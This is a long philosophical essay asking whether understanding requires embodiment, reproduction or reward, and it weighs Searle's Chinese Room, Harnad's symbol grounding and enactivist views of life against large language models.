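# Do Bodies, Reproduction and Reward Matter for Understanding? Objections to Purely Symbolic Models of Mind

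## What the objections say and what they are aimed at

In a purely symbolic model of mind, understanding is the manipulation of symbols by their form alone, as when a computer runs a program. Philosophers and psychologists have objected to such models since the 1960s, and many of their objections are based on a difference between programs and living creatures. A person who misunderstands the word "poisonous" may eat the wrong mushroom and die, but if a program misuses the word, any harm falls on the person who trusted it and not on the program.

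Critics who start from this contrast point to three things that a symbol system does not do. First, it does not maintain itself, since people pay for the electricity and replace the broken parts. The philosophers Hans Jonas, Evan Thompson and Ezequiel Di Paolo emphasize this objection, arguing that things matter only to a being that has to keep itself going. Second, it does not reproduce, so it has no ancestors that survived because they got things right. The philosopher Ruth Millikan ties meaning to selection, arguing that a state means what evolution or learning selected it to indicate. Third, it does not learn from the results of its actions. Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning (the branch of AI in which systems learn from numerical rewards), emphasizes this objection.

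Few people defend all three together, and the three are hard to combine. A woman with no children understands "poisonous" as well as her sister with four, so understanding can hardly depend on whether an individual has reproduced. Millikan's condition concerns the history behind a capacity. The biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela, whose work on self-producing systems underlies much of the argument about upkeep, treated reproduction as secondary because a living thing has to exist before it can copy itself. Software with no metabolism could in principle meet Sutton's demand.

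The two best-known arguments against purely symbolic models are John Searle's Chinese Room and Stevan Harnad's symbol grounding problem. In them, both men argue that the form of symbols alone does not supply meaning, without mentioning upkeep, descent or reward. These enter the debate afterwards, as rival proposals for what would supply it.

### The Chinese Room

Searle, an American philosopher, was answering a particular group of programmers. In the 1970s Roger Schank and colleagues at Yale wrote programs that answered questions about short stories. In one story a man orders a hamburger, gets it burned to a crisp and storms out without paying. Did he eat it? The story leaves this out, but people answer no, and Schank's program could do the same because its authors had given it a "script" of what usually happens in restaurants. According to Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*,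 enthusiasts believed that such a program literally understands the story, and also that it explains how people understand it. He called this pair of claims strong AI. (He had no quarrel with weak AI, the use of computers as a tool for studying minds.)

Searle tested the theory by imagining himself doing what it says is enough for understanding. He knows no Chinese and is locked in a room with a batch of Chinese writing. He then receives a second batch, with rules in English for matching its symbols to the first batch by shape, and a third, with rules for which symbols to hand back. The people outside call the three batches the script, the story and the questions, and the symbols he hands back the answers. With good enough rules and some practice, his answers match a native speaker's. He also answers questions in English, and to the people outside, his answers in both languages look equally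 good, although he understands only the English ones.

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* the reasoning comes down to two premises and a conclusion:

1. If strong AI is true, there is some program for Chinese that gives an understanding of Chinese to anything that runs it.
2. Searle could run that program and still understand no Chinese.
3. So strong AI is false.

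In 1984 Searle gave a broader version of the argument. He argued that programs are purely formal, while minds have contents, meaning that thoughts are about things. Form by itself neither amounts to content nor guarantees it, he claimed, so no program by itself amounts to a mind or guarantees one. He used the Chinese room as evidence that form does not guarantee content.

Searle held that machines can think, because brains are machines and brains think, and he allowed that Martians with a quite different chemistry might think too. He denied only that anything understands solely because it runs the right program. The philosopher David Chalmers parodied this argument by reasoning that a recipe is only text, that text is not enough to make something crumbly, and that following a recipe therefore cannot produce a crumbly cake. A running program is a physical process with effects of its own, so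 a point about bare form does not automatically apply to it. Searle's 1980 paper already contained a reply. The same program could run in water pipes, or in a man who knows no Chinese, so if some particular hardware does produce understanding, the program is not what explains it. That reply works only if the man and the pipes produce no understanding, so it depends on the same judgment as the Chinese room thought experiment itself.

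According to the systems reply, the man is only one component, like the processor in a computer, and the whole system, including the rulebook, scratch paper and stored symbols, understands Chinese even though he does not. Searle responded by imagining that the man memorises the rules and stored symbols, does every step in his head and leaves the room. The man now contains the entire system but still has no idea which Chinese word means hamburger. Searle argued that if the man does not understand Chinese, the system cannot either, because it is just a part of him. He added that if the standard for understanding were loose enough for the system to meet, a stomach would meet it too, because it also takes something in, processes it and gives something out.

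Searle can do without the paper by memorising the program, but this probably does not answer the objection. The philosopher Jack Copeland points out that modules in the brain may solve the equations needed for catching a cricket ball even when the catcher could not, so a part can do what the person cannot. David Cole, another philosopher, argues that if someone asks the room in Chinese how tall it is, what it had for breakfast and what it thinks of Mao, the answers will not be Searle's, since his beliefs and memories play no part in producing them. Cole and Ned Block both argue that the man with the memorised program would resemble a case of multiple personality, with a Chinese speaker and an English speaker in one head.

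Searle anticipated something like this. He wrote that the English-speaking part of the man knows that "hamburgers" refers to hamburgers, while the Chinese part knows only which squiggle follows which. But this assumes that the Chinese part doesn't understand, which is what is in dispute. Searle made the same complaint, with some justification, about his critics, who he thought simply insist that the system must understand. The thought experiment does show that whoever carries out a program need not understand what the program is about, but it doesn't settle whether anything else in the room understands.

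### The symbol grounding problem

Harnad, a psychologist, accepted Searle's verdict and in 1990 asked what else a symbol system would need. *The Symbol Grounding Problem* gives the example of a person trying to learn Chinese from a Chinese-only dictionary. The learner looks up one string of characters, finds only more strings, and never arrives at what any of them mean. The task is very hard for someone learning Chinese as a second language, though cryptologists have managed something close to it with ancient scripts by drawing on the language they already had and their knowledge of the world. Harnad thought it impossible for someone with no first language and no other source of information, and he took this to be roughly the position of a purely symbolic model of mind.

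Harnad asks how the meanings of a system's symbols could belong to the system itself. The words in a printed book have meaning only because readers supply it, and he thought the same of symbols in a computer. Grounding is whatever connects a symbol to the thing it is about, beyond its links to other symbols. Defenders of symbolic models, such as the philosopher Jerry Fodor, answered that one need only connect the symbols to the world "in the right way". Harnad replied that finding the right way is nearly the whole problem of explaining cognition. He proposed to connect symbols to the world through the senses. In the robot reply to Searle, which rests on the same idea, the computer is given a camera and limbs.

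The dictionary comparison is limited because a dictionary is a small and unusual sample of a language. It contains definitions but almost none of the reports, recipes and quarrels in which people use words, so the comparison doesn't show how much a learner could extract from those.

### What counts as purely symbolic

Harnad used "symbol system" in a strict sense, with eight conditions. The system must have physical tokens with arbitrary shapes and explicit rules for manipulating them, and the rules must themselves consist of tokens. The manipulation must depend only on the tokens' shapes and must work by combining and recombining them. The system must include both simple tokens and strings built from them. Finally, the system as a whole must have a systematic interpretation, so that its parts can stand for objects or describe states of affairs. Schank's hand-written programs meet all eight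 conditions. A thermostat behaves in accordance with the rule "turn on the furnace below 70 degrees", but it is not a symbol system because that rule is not written anywhere inside it.

Neural networks learn by adjusting the strengths of connections between simple units. In Harnad's view, they also fail to qualify as symbol systems, because their patterns of connections cannot be separated into parts and recombined according to a formal grammar. He wanted to use such networks as part of his solution. This matters now because a large language model (LLM) is a neural network.

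An LLM takes a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and returns a probability for each token that might come next. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (Lin, 2026) describes the stages of its training. In pretraining, the network predicts the next token throughout a very large body of text, and an algorithm adjusts its weights (the numbers that set its connection strengths) to reduce the error. Cross-entropy measures this error. For a single token it equals −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the network gave to the token that came next. The error is about 0.69 when *p* is one half and about 4.6 when *p* is one hundredth. The network learns vectors, which are long lists of numbers, that reflect how words are used with other words, without a programmer specifying what any word means.

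Further training then changes the same weights. Developers train the network on instructions paired with good responses, and they apply reinforcement learning from human feedback, which bases the reward on people's preferences between outputs. They also reward success that a computer can check. *Lean4AgenticRL* (2026) describes this kind of training as a basis for recent progress on long software tasks, although working out how much reward each step of a long run deserves is still an open problem.

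Text is also no longer the only input. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) uses "LLM" to include models that process images, computer code and commands to tools. Engineers wrap such a model in a harness, which is code that carries out the actions the model selects and feeds the results back to it. In September 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, described a typical training process for Claude Fable 5.1. The model was trained on material from the public internet, other public and private datasets and text generated by other models, then post-trained to shape its behaviour as an assistant. Anthropic tested it on multimodal tasks, but it outputs only text. Lin notes that an LLM's weights stay fixed in ordinary use. The results of its actions can therefore guide the rest of a task, or be stored externally for later, without changing the network.

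Whether the old objections apply to these systems is disputed. Under a strict reading of Harnad's definition, they are not symbol systems. Searle, however, wrote that his argument did not depend on the details of Schank's programs and applied to any simulation by a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. A person with enough time and paper could in principle do an LLM's arithmetic by hand without learning any Chinese. Searle also considered a program that copies the firing of a Chinese speaker's neurons, and he denied that it would understand Chinese. The philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland and Andy Clark thought Searle was right about rule-based programs but wrong to extend his conclusion to neural networks.

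Harnad's position has not softened as the technology has changed. According to *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026), he argued in 2024 that LLMs do not understand language, though he granted that nobody is clear why they perform so well. In his view, adding pictures only turns the Chinese-only dictionary into a Chinese-image dictionary, because the images also reach the model as statistics. In *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*, Rhee (2026) finds the old worry sharper than before and calls it the vector grounding problem, a newer name taken from the philosophers Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière. The problem is how a list of numbers could be about anything.

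In 2001 the computer scientist Robert Damper dismissed the Chinese Room thought experiment, arguing that a program able to converse like a Chinese speaker was science fiction. That objection no longer holds, because programs now converse fluently in Chinese.

### Three senses of understanding

Some of the disagreement is about the word "understand". Schank explained that he meant his program could build a linked causal chain of what happened in a story. The psychologist Steven Pinker thinks Searle was merely exploring how English speakers use the verb. Searle accepted that understanding comes in degrees (he understood French less well than English, and German less well still) but insisted that the computer understands nothing. It helps to ask exactly what he thought the computer lacked.

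Functional understanding is the ability to use information correctly across many tasks, whether or not the system feels anything. For the word "poisonous", this would include sorting mushrooms from a description, working out whether a dose is dangerous and noticing when someone uses the word jokingly. Tests can measure this ability, and Lin credits current models with a substantial amount of it in bounded domains. Sceptics often accept that models perform well but dispute that this counts as understanding. The overview *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Yildirim and Paul use the term "instrumental knowledge" for statistical connections that yield useful predictions without a grounded grasp of concepts.

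Referential understanding requires that a system's words be about things in the world, as "Paris" is about the city. The linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argue that training on form alone cannot connect words to anything outside language, in particular to what speakers intend. Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen answer, in Rhee's account, that the words in the training text have histories of use. People can refer to Napoleon without having met him because they got the name from other speakers, and a model might inherit it in the same way. Rhee accepts this derivative kind of reference. *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) is harsher, claiming that humans supply all the grounding and that a model can only reduce it, by producing falsehoods.

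Understanding can also mean that things matter to the one who understands. The philosopher John Haugeland said that computers "don't give a damn", a line that appears in Lancaster University's *The Prospects for AI*. His examples are stories that depend on guilt, shame or embarrassment. He thought that following them requires a sense of oneself as someone whom such things could diminish. The contrast over "poisonous" concerns this sense of understanding. Even if a program passed every toxicology exam and its word "poisonous" referred to poison, nothing would be at stake for it.

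Searle later restated his conclusion in terms of consciousness, and Harnad too came to think that what the room lacks is feeling. This is a further claim, because the 1980 argument does not directly rule out the view that a program understands Chinese without feeling anything.

Evidence about one sense of "understanding" often has no bearing on another. For example, we can't tell from a system's high marks in toxicology whether it has anything to lose, or from its lack of hunger whether it will get a dose wrong.

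### Three strengths of claim

Critics also differ in how strongly they mean that understanding "needs" something more than symbols. The strongest claim is that, as a matter of logic, nothing without the missing ingredient could understand, however well it performed. Searle's thesis about programs is a claim of this kind, so no cleverer program could have changed his mind. His claim about biology is weaker. He considered it an empirical question whether a different chemistry could support thought, like whether photosynthesis could work without chlorophyll.

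A claim of practical necessity is about what anyone will manage to build or train. Harnad made one when he asked who could say that a machine would pass the Turing Test (conversation that a judge cannot tell from a person's) without drawing on sensory and motor abilities. Experience can count against such a claim. The fluency of models trained mainly on text is strong evidence against it for conversation, but not for physical skills. The title of *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment* (2026) shows that one can also require a connection to the world without requiring a body. A claim that some ingredient would help is weaker still. The cognitive scientist Tom Ziemke argues that a robot with layered systems of bodily regulation may ground emotion and meaning, which leaves open whether something else could do so.

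The most modest claim is that humans happen to understand in a certain way. One example is embodied simulation, the hypothesis that people reuse the brain's machinery for perceiving and moving when they take in language. Trott, in *Humans, LLMs, and the symbol grounding problem (pt. 1)*, distinguishes evidence that simulation occurs from evidence for a strong version of the hypothesis, that comprehension depends on it. After reading that someone hammered a nail into a wall, people recognise a picture of a horizontal nail faster than a picture of a vertical one. So some simulation occurs, but it might be a by-product, and the evidence for the strong version is patchier. Even if the strong version is true, it is a fact about human brains. Experiments on people cannot show that no machine could comprehend without simulation, so that claim would need a further argument.

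## The view that words get their meaning through sensing and acting

Most people know what a hamburger is because they have seen, eaten or made one, or because somebody explained it using things they had already seen and eaten. The man in Searle's Chinese room has never connected the Chinese word for hamburger with any such experience. Supporters of the robot reply would put the computer in a robot with cameras, arms and wheels and let it learn as a child does. They concede that a computer shut in a room does not know what its words mean, but hold that suitable causal links to the world would change that. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists Fodor, Harnad, Daniel Dennett and Margaret Boden among those who have endorsed some version of this reply.

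A 1981 thought experiment by the philosopher Hilary Putnam supports the same idea. Putnam imagined a brain in a vat, wired to a computer that feeds it a virtual world. The brain might produce sentences that sound like English, but its word "vat" would not refer to vats, because it has never had contact with one. If contact with things matters that much even for a human brain, a robot that has it should be better able to refer to things than a program that doesn't.

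### Searle's answer and Harnad's rejoinder

Searle answered by imagining himself inside the robot. His task is the same as before, except that some of the symbols now come from a television camera and some of those he hands back move the robot's arms and legs. Nobody tells him this, and he learns nothing about hamburgers, because the camera only gives him more symbols to match.

Fodor objected at once that a man relaying signals inside a robot's head may be the wrong kind of causal link, and that this doesn't show that every kind would fail. It is also unclear whether the robot's answers or those of Searle, the man inside it, should decide whether there is understanding. If someone asked the robot in Chinese what it sees, it might say that it sees an old friend, while Searle, if asked by phone, would say that he sees only the walls around him.

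Harnad (1991) gave a more careful reply in *Other Bodies, Other Minds*. He thinks the Chinese room argument works against programs only because the same program can run on any suitable hardware, including a man. Sensors are different because a camera, for example, converts light into an electrical signal (transduction), and nobody can do that by following rules about symbols.

Suppose the question is whether the robot really sees. To show that it doesn't, Searle has to do everything that goes on inside the robot without seeing anything himself. If he takes only the signals that come out of the camera, he leaves out what the camera does, and it is no surprise that he doesn't see. If he also does what the camera does, by looking at the objects, then he does see.

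This shows that Searle cannot be the whole robot, so we can learn little about the robot from his own lack of understanding, but it doesn't show that the robot understands. It also creates a problem for Harnad, who says that if Searle takes only the camera's output, the systems reply "would be perfectly correct", yet calls the same reply hand-waving when people use it to defend the original room. He treats the cases differently because Searle could memorise everything in the room, whereas nobody can memorise a camera. That difference is real, but it makes a lot depend on the camera when everything behind it might still be an ordinary program.

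Harnad's position is more demanding than the usual robot reply. *Harnad responds*, part of an exchange with the computer scientist Pat Hayes, distinguishes a computer with a camera plugged into it from a system that partly consists of sensors. Harnad thinks people are largely sensors and motors, together with internal copies of what these register, and that the activity of these parts is an essential part of thinking. If he is right, a standard computer with a webcam still lacks something essential to thinking.

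Searle (1993), in *The Failures of Computationalism*, complained that Harnad had added sensors because a man in a room can't imitate them, not because anyone studying the brain had found that they produce thought. Perhaps the robot escapes the Chinese room, he wrote, "but who cares?" Harnad, in *Harnad responds*, pointed out that much of the nervous system consists of sensory and motor machinery, and that any robot able to act in the world needs sensors anyway. Dietrich, in *The Ubiquity of Computation*, denied that transduction is special enough to block Searle's argument.

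Searle has a point here. The fact that a thought experiment can't refute a theory is a poor reason to believe the theory. Supporters of this view need to explain how sensing gives a word its meaning, and Harnad had published one such explanation in 1990.

### Horses, stripes and zebras

Harnad begins with people's ability to tell one horse from another and their ability to identify an animal as a horse. He thinks these abilities need different mechanisms.

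A system needs only sensory images to tell two horses apart. These images, which Harnad calls iconic representations, are internal copies that preserve the shapes the animals cast on the retina. The system lays one copy over the other and registers how far they differ, without needing to know what either animal is.

Naming is harder, because images of horses vary endlessly and blend into images of mules and donkeys. The system has to filter the images down to the features that reliably separate horses from animals it might confuse with them. Harnad calls the result a categorical representation. Evolution may have supplied a few of these filters, but it could hardly have supplied one for every category people would need, so the system must learn most of them. Harnad suggested training a neural network to do this, using images and feedback about their correct names. The network may have to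 find better features when it encounters a new kind of animal.

At this stage "horse" is an arbitrary label that the system produces when it senses a horse. Harnad does not count this as meaning yet. He calls a set of such labels "just an inert taxonomy", and a sensory image of a horse has no more meaning than the image in a camera. The labels start to work as words when the system can combine them into statements about which things belong to which categories.

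Suppose the system has learned detectors for "horse" and for "stripes". Someone then tells it:

"zebra" = "horse" & "stripes"

A system that can already recognise horses and stripes can recognise a zebra the first time it meets one if it has been told that a zebra is a horse with stripes. "Zebra" gets its grounding from "horse" and "stripes", which were already grounded. A system with no horse detector would learn from the same sentence only that one unknown string goes with two others. In Harnad's scheme, both the shapes of the symbols and the sensory images behind "horse" and "stripes" therefore constrain what the system can correctly say about zebras.

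The definition is rough, since a horse with painted stripes would satisfy it. Harnad accepts this, because a description only has to separate a thing from the alternatives that the learner is likely to meet. Abstract words are a more serious difficulty. He answers that the same procedure repeats. A definition is grounded if all its content words are grounded, through however many layers of definition. (Words like "if" refer to nothing, and he thinks people can learn them from their use.) The chain is easy to follow for "zebra", but for "democracy" it would have to run through words like "vote", "law" and "consent", and it is unclear which features of a sensory image a detector for consent would use.

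### How many words need direct grounding

If words can inherit grounding, a learner needs to learn only some of them through direct experience. Harnad and colleagues tried to measure how many by treating a dictionary as a network, with an arrow from each defining word to each word it helps to define.

A grounding set is a group of words that, once known, allow a person to learn every other word in the dictionary by looking up definitions in the right order. A learner gets stuck only at a circle of definitions in which every word is unknown. A grounding set must therefore include at least one word from every circle, and any group of words that does so is a grounding set. *The Latent Structure of Dictionaries* (2014) identifies a grounding set with what graph theory calls a feedback vertex set, a set of points whose removal leaves a network with no loops. Finding the smallest one is NP-hard,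 which means no known method is fast for every large network.

*Hierarchies in Dictionary Definition Space* (2009) works through a toy dictionary. No definition in it uses "apple", "banana" or "tomato", so these can be removed first. "Fruit", "red" and "yellow" then define none of the remaining words and can be removed too, followed by "color" and "edible". The six words left form three pairs: "good" and "bad", "dark" and "light", and "no" and "not". A learner who knows one word from each pair can work out every other word in the dictionary, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 smallest grounding sets of three words each.

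According to *Hidden Structure and Function in the Lexicon* (2013), the same stripping procedure removes about 90% of a real dictionary and leaves a kernel of words that can define all the rest. The kernel contains a great many smallest grounding sets, each of which Harnad puts at roughly 1,000 words. Words deeper in this structure tend to be more common and learned earlier in childhood, though he describes the correlation as mild.

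The figure of 1,000 is rough because the method behind it simplifies a good deal. *Approaching the Source of Symbol Grounding with Confluent Reductions* (2025) notes that the earlier measurements used only the first definition of each content word, so a word like "light" was counted in only one sense. Harnad himself warns that lexicographers write for adults who already know thousands of words, and that a child surely grounds far more than the minimum. The method also picks out words that break circles of definitions, whether or not anyone could learn them by looking. In the toy dictionary it discards "apple" and "red", which are about the easiest words to teach by pointing. The measurements show how far definitions can stretch a small vocabulary, but they are not evidence that the vocabulary has to come from seeing and touching.

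### The robotic Turing test

Harnad proposed a harder version of the Turing Test to tell when a system is grounded enough. He calls Turing's conversational version T2 and the harder one T3. To pass T3, a robot must do everything people can do with objects and with other people, so well that nobody can tell it from a person, even over a lifetime. Its words must also fit its actions, so if it talks sensibly about cups, it must be able to find one, pick it up and notice when it is empty.

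Harnad defends T3 by arguing that people have no better test for one another. We believe that other people have minds because they behave as we do, so it would be arbitrary to deny a mind to a robot that behaves that way too. Searle replied that behaviour is irrelevant, since an electric engine and a petrol engine can produce the same power through different internal processes. Harnad agrees that passing T3 doesn't guarantee a mind. He holds that a thought has meaning only because there is something it is like to think it, and he leaves open whether grounding gives a robot meanings of its own or only makes it easier for us to read meanings into it. So even on his account, sensing and acting may be necessary for understanding without being enough.

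Blind people are a difficult case for any theory that relies on vision. Harnad responds that one should model the ordinary case first, and he doubts that a mind could survive the loss of every sense, but Chalmers argues that a being with no senses could still think.

### LLMs as ungrounded teachers

In 1991 Harnad found it hard to imagine a machine that could chat coherently about objects "till doomsday" without ever having encountered any. LLMs now do something close to that. Harnad's *Language writ large* (2025) attributes their success partly to learning from text written by people whose words were grounded in sensing and acting. His *Category Learning, Turing Testing, LLMs & Symbol Grounding* (December 2025) calls this cheating on the Turing Test with a superhuman set of crib notes.

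A footnote in Harnad's 1990 paper says that learning Chinese from a dictionary would be just as impossible with the whole of Chinese literature added. LLMs have shown this to be wrong if it meant learning to converse. Harnad now treats it as a claim about acquiring meaning, which no conversation could count against. His prediction about performance failed, and only the theory supports his claim about meaning.

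He adds that an LLM can pass grounding on to somebody else without having any. His example is a castaway on an island where the only food is mushrooms, some of them poisonous. The castaway can learn which are safe through risky trial and error, or from someone who describes the features that mark the safe ones. The description helps only if the castaway can already recognise those features, but the speaker doesn't need to be able to. People learn from dictionaries, which can't recognise mushrooms either. The learner could even be a robot, if it had grounded enough words of its own.

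This much is convincing, and it grants LLMs a lot, because to teach the castaway a model has to pick out the features that separate safe mushrooms from deadly ones. Harnad also claims that a model could never ground itself afterwards. In the blog post *“Body Awareness”?* he rejects the idea of adding connections that hang like jellyfish tentacles from an LLM's words down to the things they name. He says grounding has to start with the senses and work upwards. But he states this as a principle, and it's hard to see why the order should matter so much. If one robot learned 1,000 categories and then read a library, and another read the library first and then learned the categories, they could end up with the same connections. We would need experiments to find out what a robot that read first could do.

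Others doubt that meaning requires direct sensing. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) suggests that the right patterns of words occurring together are enough to ground a model's output, provided that those patterns have the right causes. People write "smoke" near "fire" partly because they have seen the two together, so the world indirectly affects the text. *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* distinguishes this kind of grounding, a reliable channel of information from the world, from perception and from taking part in a community where people ask for and give reasons. It concludes that LLMs do not solve the grounding problem. The distinction is still useful because Harnad's detectors deal mainly with perception, while other defenders of embodiment put more weight on action or social interaction.

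### Acting without a model, and learning in company

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, wanted to drop the symbols as well. In *Intelligence without Representation* (1991) he described mobile robots he had designed in layers, each linking sensing to movement. The lowest layer keeps the robot from bumping into things, the next makes it wander, and another sends it towards distant places it can see. Higher layers can override lower ones. The robot has no central model of the room because it can always look again, and Brooks thought it better to use the world as its own model.

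Brooks also argued that evolution took billions of years to produce animals that perceive and move well, but very little time after that to produce language. He inferred that language and reasoning must be fairly simple once a creature can cope with its surroundings. AI has developed in the opposite order, becoming fluent in language before robots could handle objects well. This shows that engineers needn't follow evolution's order, but it doesn't refute Brooks, because the models learned language from people, who have bodies.

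His robots also leave most of the grounding problem unaddressed. The philosopher David Kirsh replied in the same year that there is a limit to what a creature can do without concepts. A robot that responds only to what is in front of it has no use for words, which people use largely to talk about things that are elsewhere, are over, or never happened.

In *Experience Grounds Language* (2020), Yonatan Bisk, Ari Holtzman, Jesse Thomason and colleagues ranked five kinds of experience a system can learn language from: a small collection of text, the text of the internet, sights and sounds, action with a body, and social life. As a test, they asked whether an orange is more like a baseball or a banana. A system might learn from text that oranges and baseballs both roll, and from video something about how they squash. A system that has handled all three would know that the orange and the baseball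 are similar to hold and throw, and that the orange and the banana both have a peel and give way under pressure.

The last step is included because people use language to get things done with other people. Someone who makes a promise or a joke learns from the listener whether it worked, and Bisk and colleagues argued that a learner needs such partners as well as objects. Today's assistants talk with people constantly, but their weights are fixed during use, so they gain little lasting benefit from these conversations until they are trained further. The argument is about what is necessary in practice, so evidence about what such systems learn can count against it.

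Incao, Mazzola and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap for Embodied and Social Grounding in LLMs*, go further and argue that giving an LLM a robot body to control is not enough. They say the body has to shape how the system perceives, and the system has to build up experience over time and share it with others. Much of their evidence concerns human development. For example, toddlers get better at locating sounds as they gain control of their heads, and children of five to seven can judge the relative weight of a box by watching someone lift it. These findings show that movement and social interaction improve human perception, but they don't show that a machine needs them to mean anything by "heavy".

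### Does a car with sensors understand?

In 1980 Searle listed his car among the things that understand nothing. A modern car, though, may use cameras and radar to brake by itself when someone steps into the road. Some state inside it responds to pedestrians and makes it stop for them, regardless of how its owner interprets that state. If sensing and acting give meaning, that state seems to have a little.

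Harnad would call this grounding in a trivial sense. He says the same of a digital camera, whose internal states are tied to the light that falls on it, but he denies that this gives the camera beliefs. He argues that a simple system's states can be interpreted in too many ways. The car's state could mean "pedestrian", "upright moving thing" or "brake now", and nothing the car does would favour one over the others. The more a system can do, the fewer interpretations fit everything it does, and he thinks only a system on the scale of T3 narrows them down to something like human thoughts.

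That is a sensible account of when we are entitled to read a particular meaning into a machine. It explains less well when a machine has one, because it gives no reason to expect a threshold anywhere between the car and the person. Harnad himself told the Churchlands that he saw no basis for expecting more speed or complexity to turn symbol manipulation into a mind, and a critic could say the same about adding more sensors and skills. It is more natural to conclude that the car has a very narrow functional understanding of pedestrians, which lets it avoid them but not tell that one of them is lost. This understanding doesn't imply that anything matters to the car.

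### Why movement should matter

Harnad dismisses pictures as more statistics, and Incao and colleagues say that linking vision with text can't produce meaning. They compare it to seeing an unknown Aramaic word next to an unfamiliar object, which only adds a second thing one doesn't understand. But the argument seems to work equally well against movement, since a motor command is also a string of numbers, and the man inside Searle's robot sends out many of them without learning anything. If linking pictures to words can't supply meaning, defenders of action have to explain why linking pictures to arm movements is different.

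Harnad's early theory is hard to reconcile with his objection to models that learn from pictures. In 1990 he set motor skills aside in a footnote, assuming they would work like the senses. To explain how "horse" gets its meaning, he proposed a network that learns from images and their correct names, much as an image classifier does. By December 2025 he was calling motor skills critical. Either his original account of "horse" left out something essential, or his objection is too strong.

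One possible answer is that acting lets a learner discover its own mistakes, as when a robot grips a cup too loosely and drops it. But a system that only watches video can also discover its mistakes, by predicting the next frame and comparing the prediction with what appears. Acting does help a learner separate causes from coincidences, because it can push the cup and see what changes. This is a good reason to expect robots to learn some things faster or better, but it is hard to see why the ability to act would make a symbol refer to cups if it didn't already.

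Harnad's later work contains a better answer. He argues that categorizing is mainly a matter of doing the right thing with the right kind of thing, and that naming comes late. Animals sort food from poison without words. On this account, the difference between two kinds of mushroom matters because of what happens to whoever eats them. But the account then has to explain what makes an action right. A castaway who chooses the wrong mushroom falls ill, while a robot that puts it in its basket gets a lower score, which somebody else decided. If that difference matters to meaning, sensors and motors are not enough, and the theory must also explain how an outcome can be good or bad for the system itself.

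## The view that only a self-maintaining body makes things matter

Enactivists, a group of philosophers, biologists and roboticists, hold that an outcome can be good or bad for a system only if the system's continued existence depends on what it does. They think living things make sense of their surroundings by working to stay alive in them. In their view, giving a machine cameras and arms does not make anything good or bad for it if it will go on existing whatever it does.

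### The hungry man in the Chinese room

Nasuto and Bishop, in *Of (zombie) mice and animats*, argue for this with a new version of Searle's Chinese room thought experiment. Someone passes a note into the room that asks, in Chinese, "Are you hungry?" Searle can answer questions about hamburgers by following the rulebook, because rules can capture how words for outside things go together. But he can't use rules about words to work out whether he himself is hungry. He might hand back the Chinese for "No thanks, I've just had lunch" when he has eaten nothing for two days. Nasuto and Bishop think he would fail in the same way if asked whether he likes a story or believes it. He could still discuss his questioners' hunger well, since for him that is a fact about the outside world.

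They then imagine cruel experimenters who lock the door and wait. Searle can't ask for food or water in Chinese, so he dies. His answers about hamburgers would presumably have stayed fluent until he was too weak to write.

The story shows that the room's fluency has no connection with the needs of the man who produces it, but not that understanding requires needs. Suppose the experimenters fit Searle with a blood-sugar monitor that prints a certain Chinese character when the reading is low, and the rulebook tells him to copy out that character whenever he receives the question about hunger. His answer would now be true, and somebody might bring him lunch, but he would still have no idea what he had written. The original room therefore gave false answers because it lacked a sensor. A laptop does something similar to the modified room when it displays a low-battery warning. The systems reply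 also raises the old problem of whom "you" refers to in the question. If the Chinese answers belong to somebody other than Searle, his hunger doesn't determine whether they are true.

Nasuto and Bishop expect this response and reply that more sensors only make the rulebook longer. They don't think movement is special in itself either, since the brain registers it as one more pattern of nerve activity. They think the chemistry of a living body is special, because it has drives from the whole organism down to the single cell. These drives make an animal act, and make it use information in ways that serve them, whereas a rulebook doesn't make anyone do anything. Even with the blood-sugar monitor, the room would ask for food only because somebody had written that rule. If the rule had been to decline food politely, nothing in the rulebook would have made that a mistake.

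This seems to be the stronger part of their argument. It raises the question of what makes a need a system's own rather than one that somebody else wrote in. Enactivists answer it with a theory of what living things are.

### Jonas on metabolism and need

Much of the theory comes from Hans Jonas, a student of the philosopher Martin Heidegger. Froese and Ziemke (2009), in *Enactive artificial intelligence*, describe his criticism of cybernetics, the mid-century science of feedback and control. Its founders had tried to explain purpose as feedback, as when a torpedo senses its target and corrects its course. Jonas objected that the torpedo exists in the same way whether or not its mechanism is running, whereas for an organism "to be going is its very existence".

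A bacterium takes in sugar, breaks it down for energy, builds new parts to replace those that wear out and expels the waste. Its matter is always changing, and it lasts only as long as this exchange continues. Jonas called this condition "needful freedom", since the bacterium is not tied to any particular matter but always needs a fresh supply. A robot, by contrast, remains the same robot when its battery is flat, and its owner can recharge it a year later.

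Jonas concluded that we can attribute concern to anything that exists by constantly regenerating itself, and that its minimum concern is to carry on being. Such a thing makes itself distinct from its surroundings by keeping itself going, and because it can always fail to do so, events can be good or bad for it. Villalobos and Ward (2015), in *Living Systems*, quote a related point that Evan Thompson makes about bacteria. Sucrose is a real chemical whether or not anything eats it, but it is food only in relation to a metabolism that can use it.

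Jonas draws the contrast a little too sharply. Laboratories keep bacteria in freezers for years and then revive them, so some living things can stop and start again much as a robot can. A weaker version of his point still holds, since a thawed bacterium, unlike an idle robot, falls apart unless it starts maintaining itself again.

### Autopoiesis

Maturana and Varela tried to define the organisation of living things more precisely. In the early 1970s they coined the word "autopoiesis", which means self-production. In the definition that Froese and Ziemke use, an autopoietic system is a network of processes that produce components, and these components continually regenerate the network and make the system a distinct unit in its surroundings.

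Their standard example is a single bacterial cell. Chemical reactions inside the cell make the molecules of its membrane, and the membrane keeps the chemicals close enough together to react. Neither the reactions nor the membrane could last without the other. The wheels of a watch, by contrast, work together but do not make one another.

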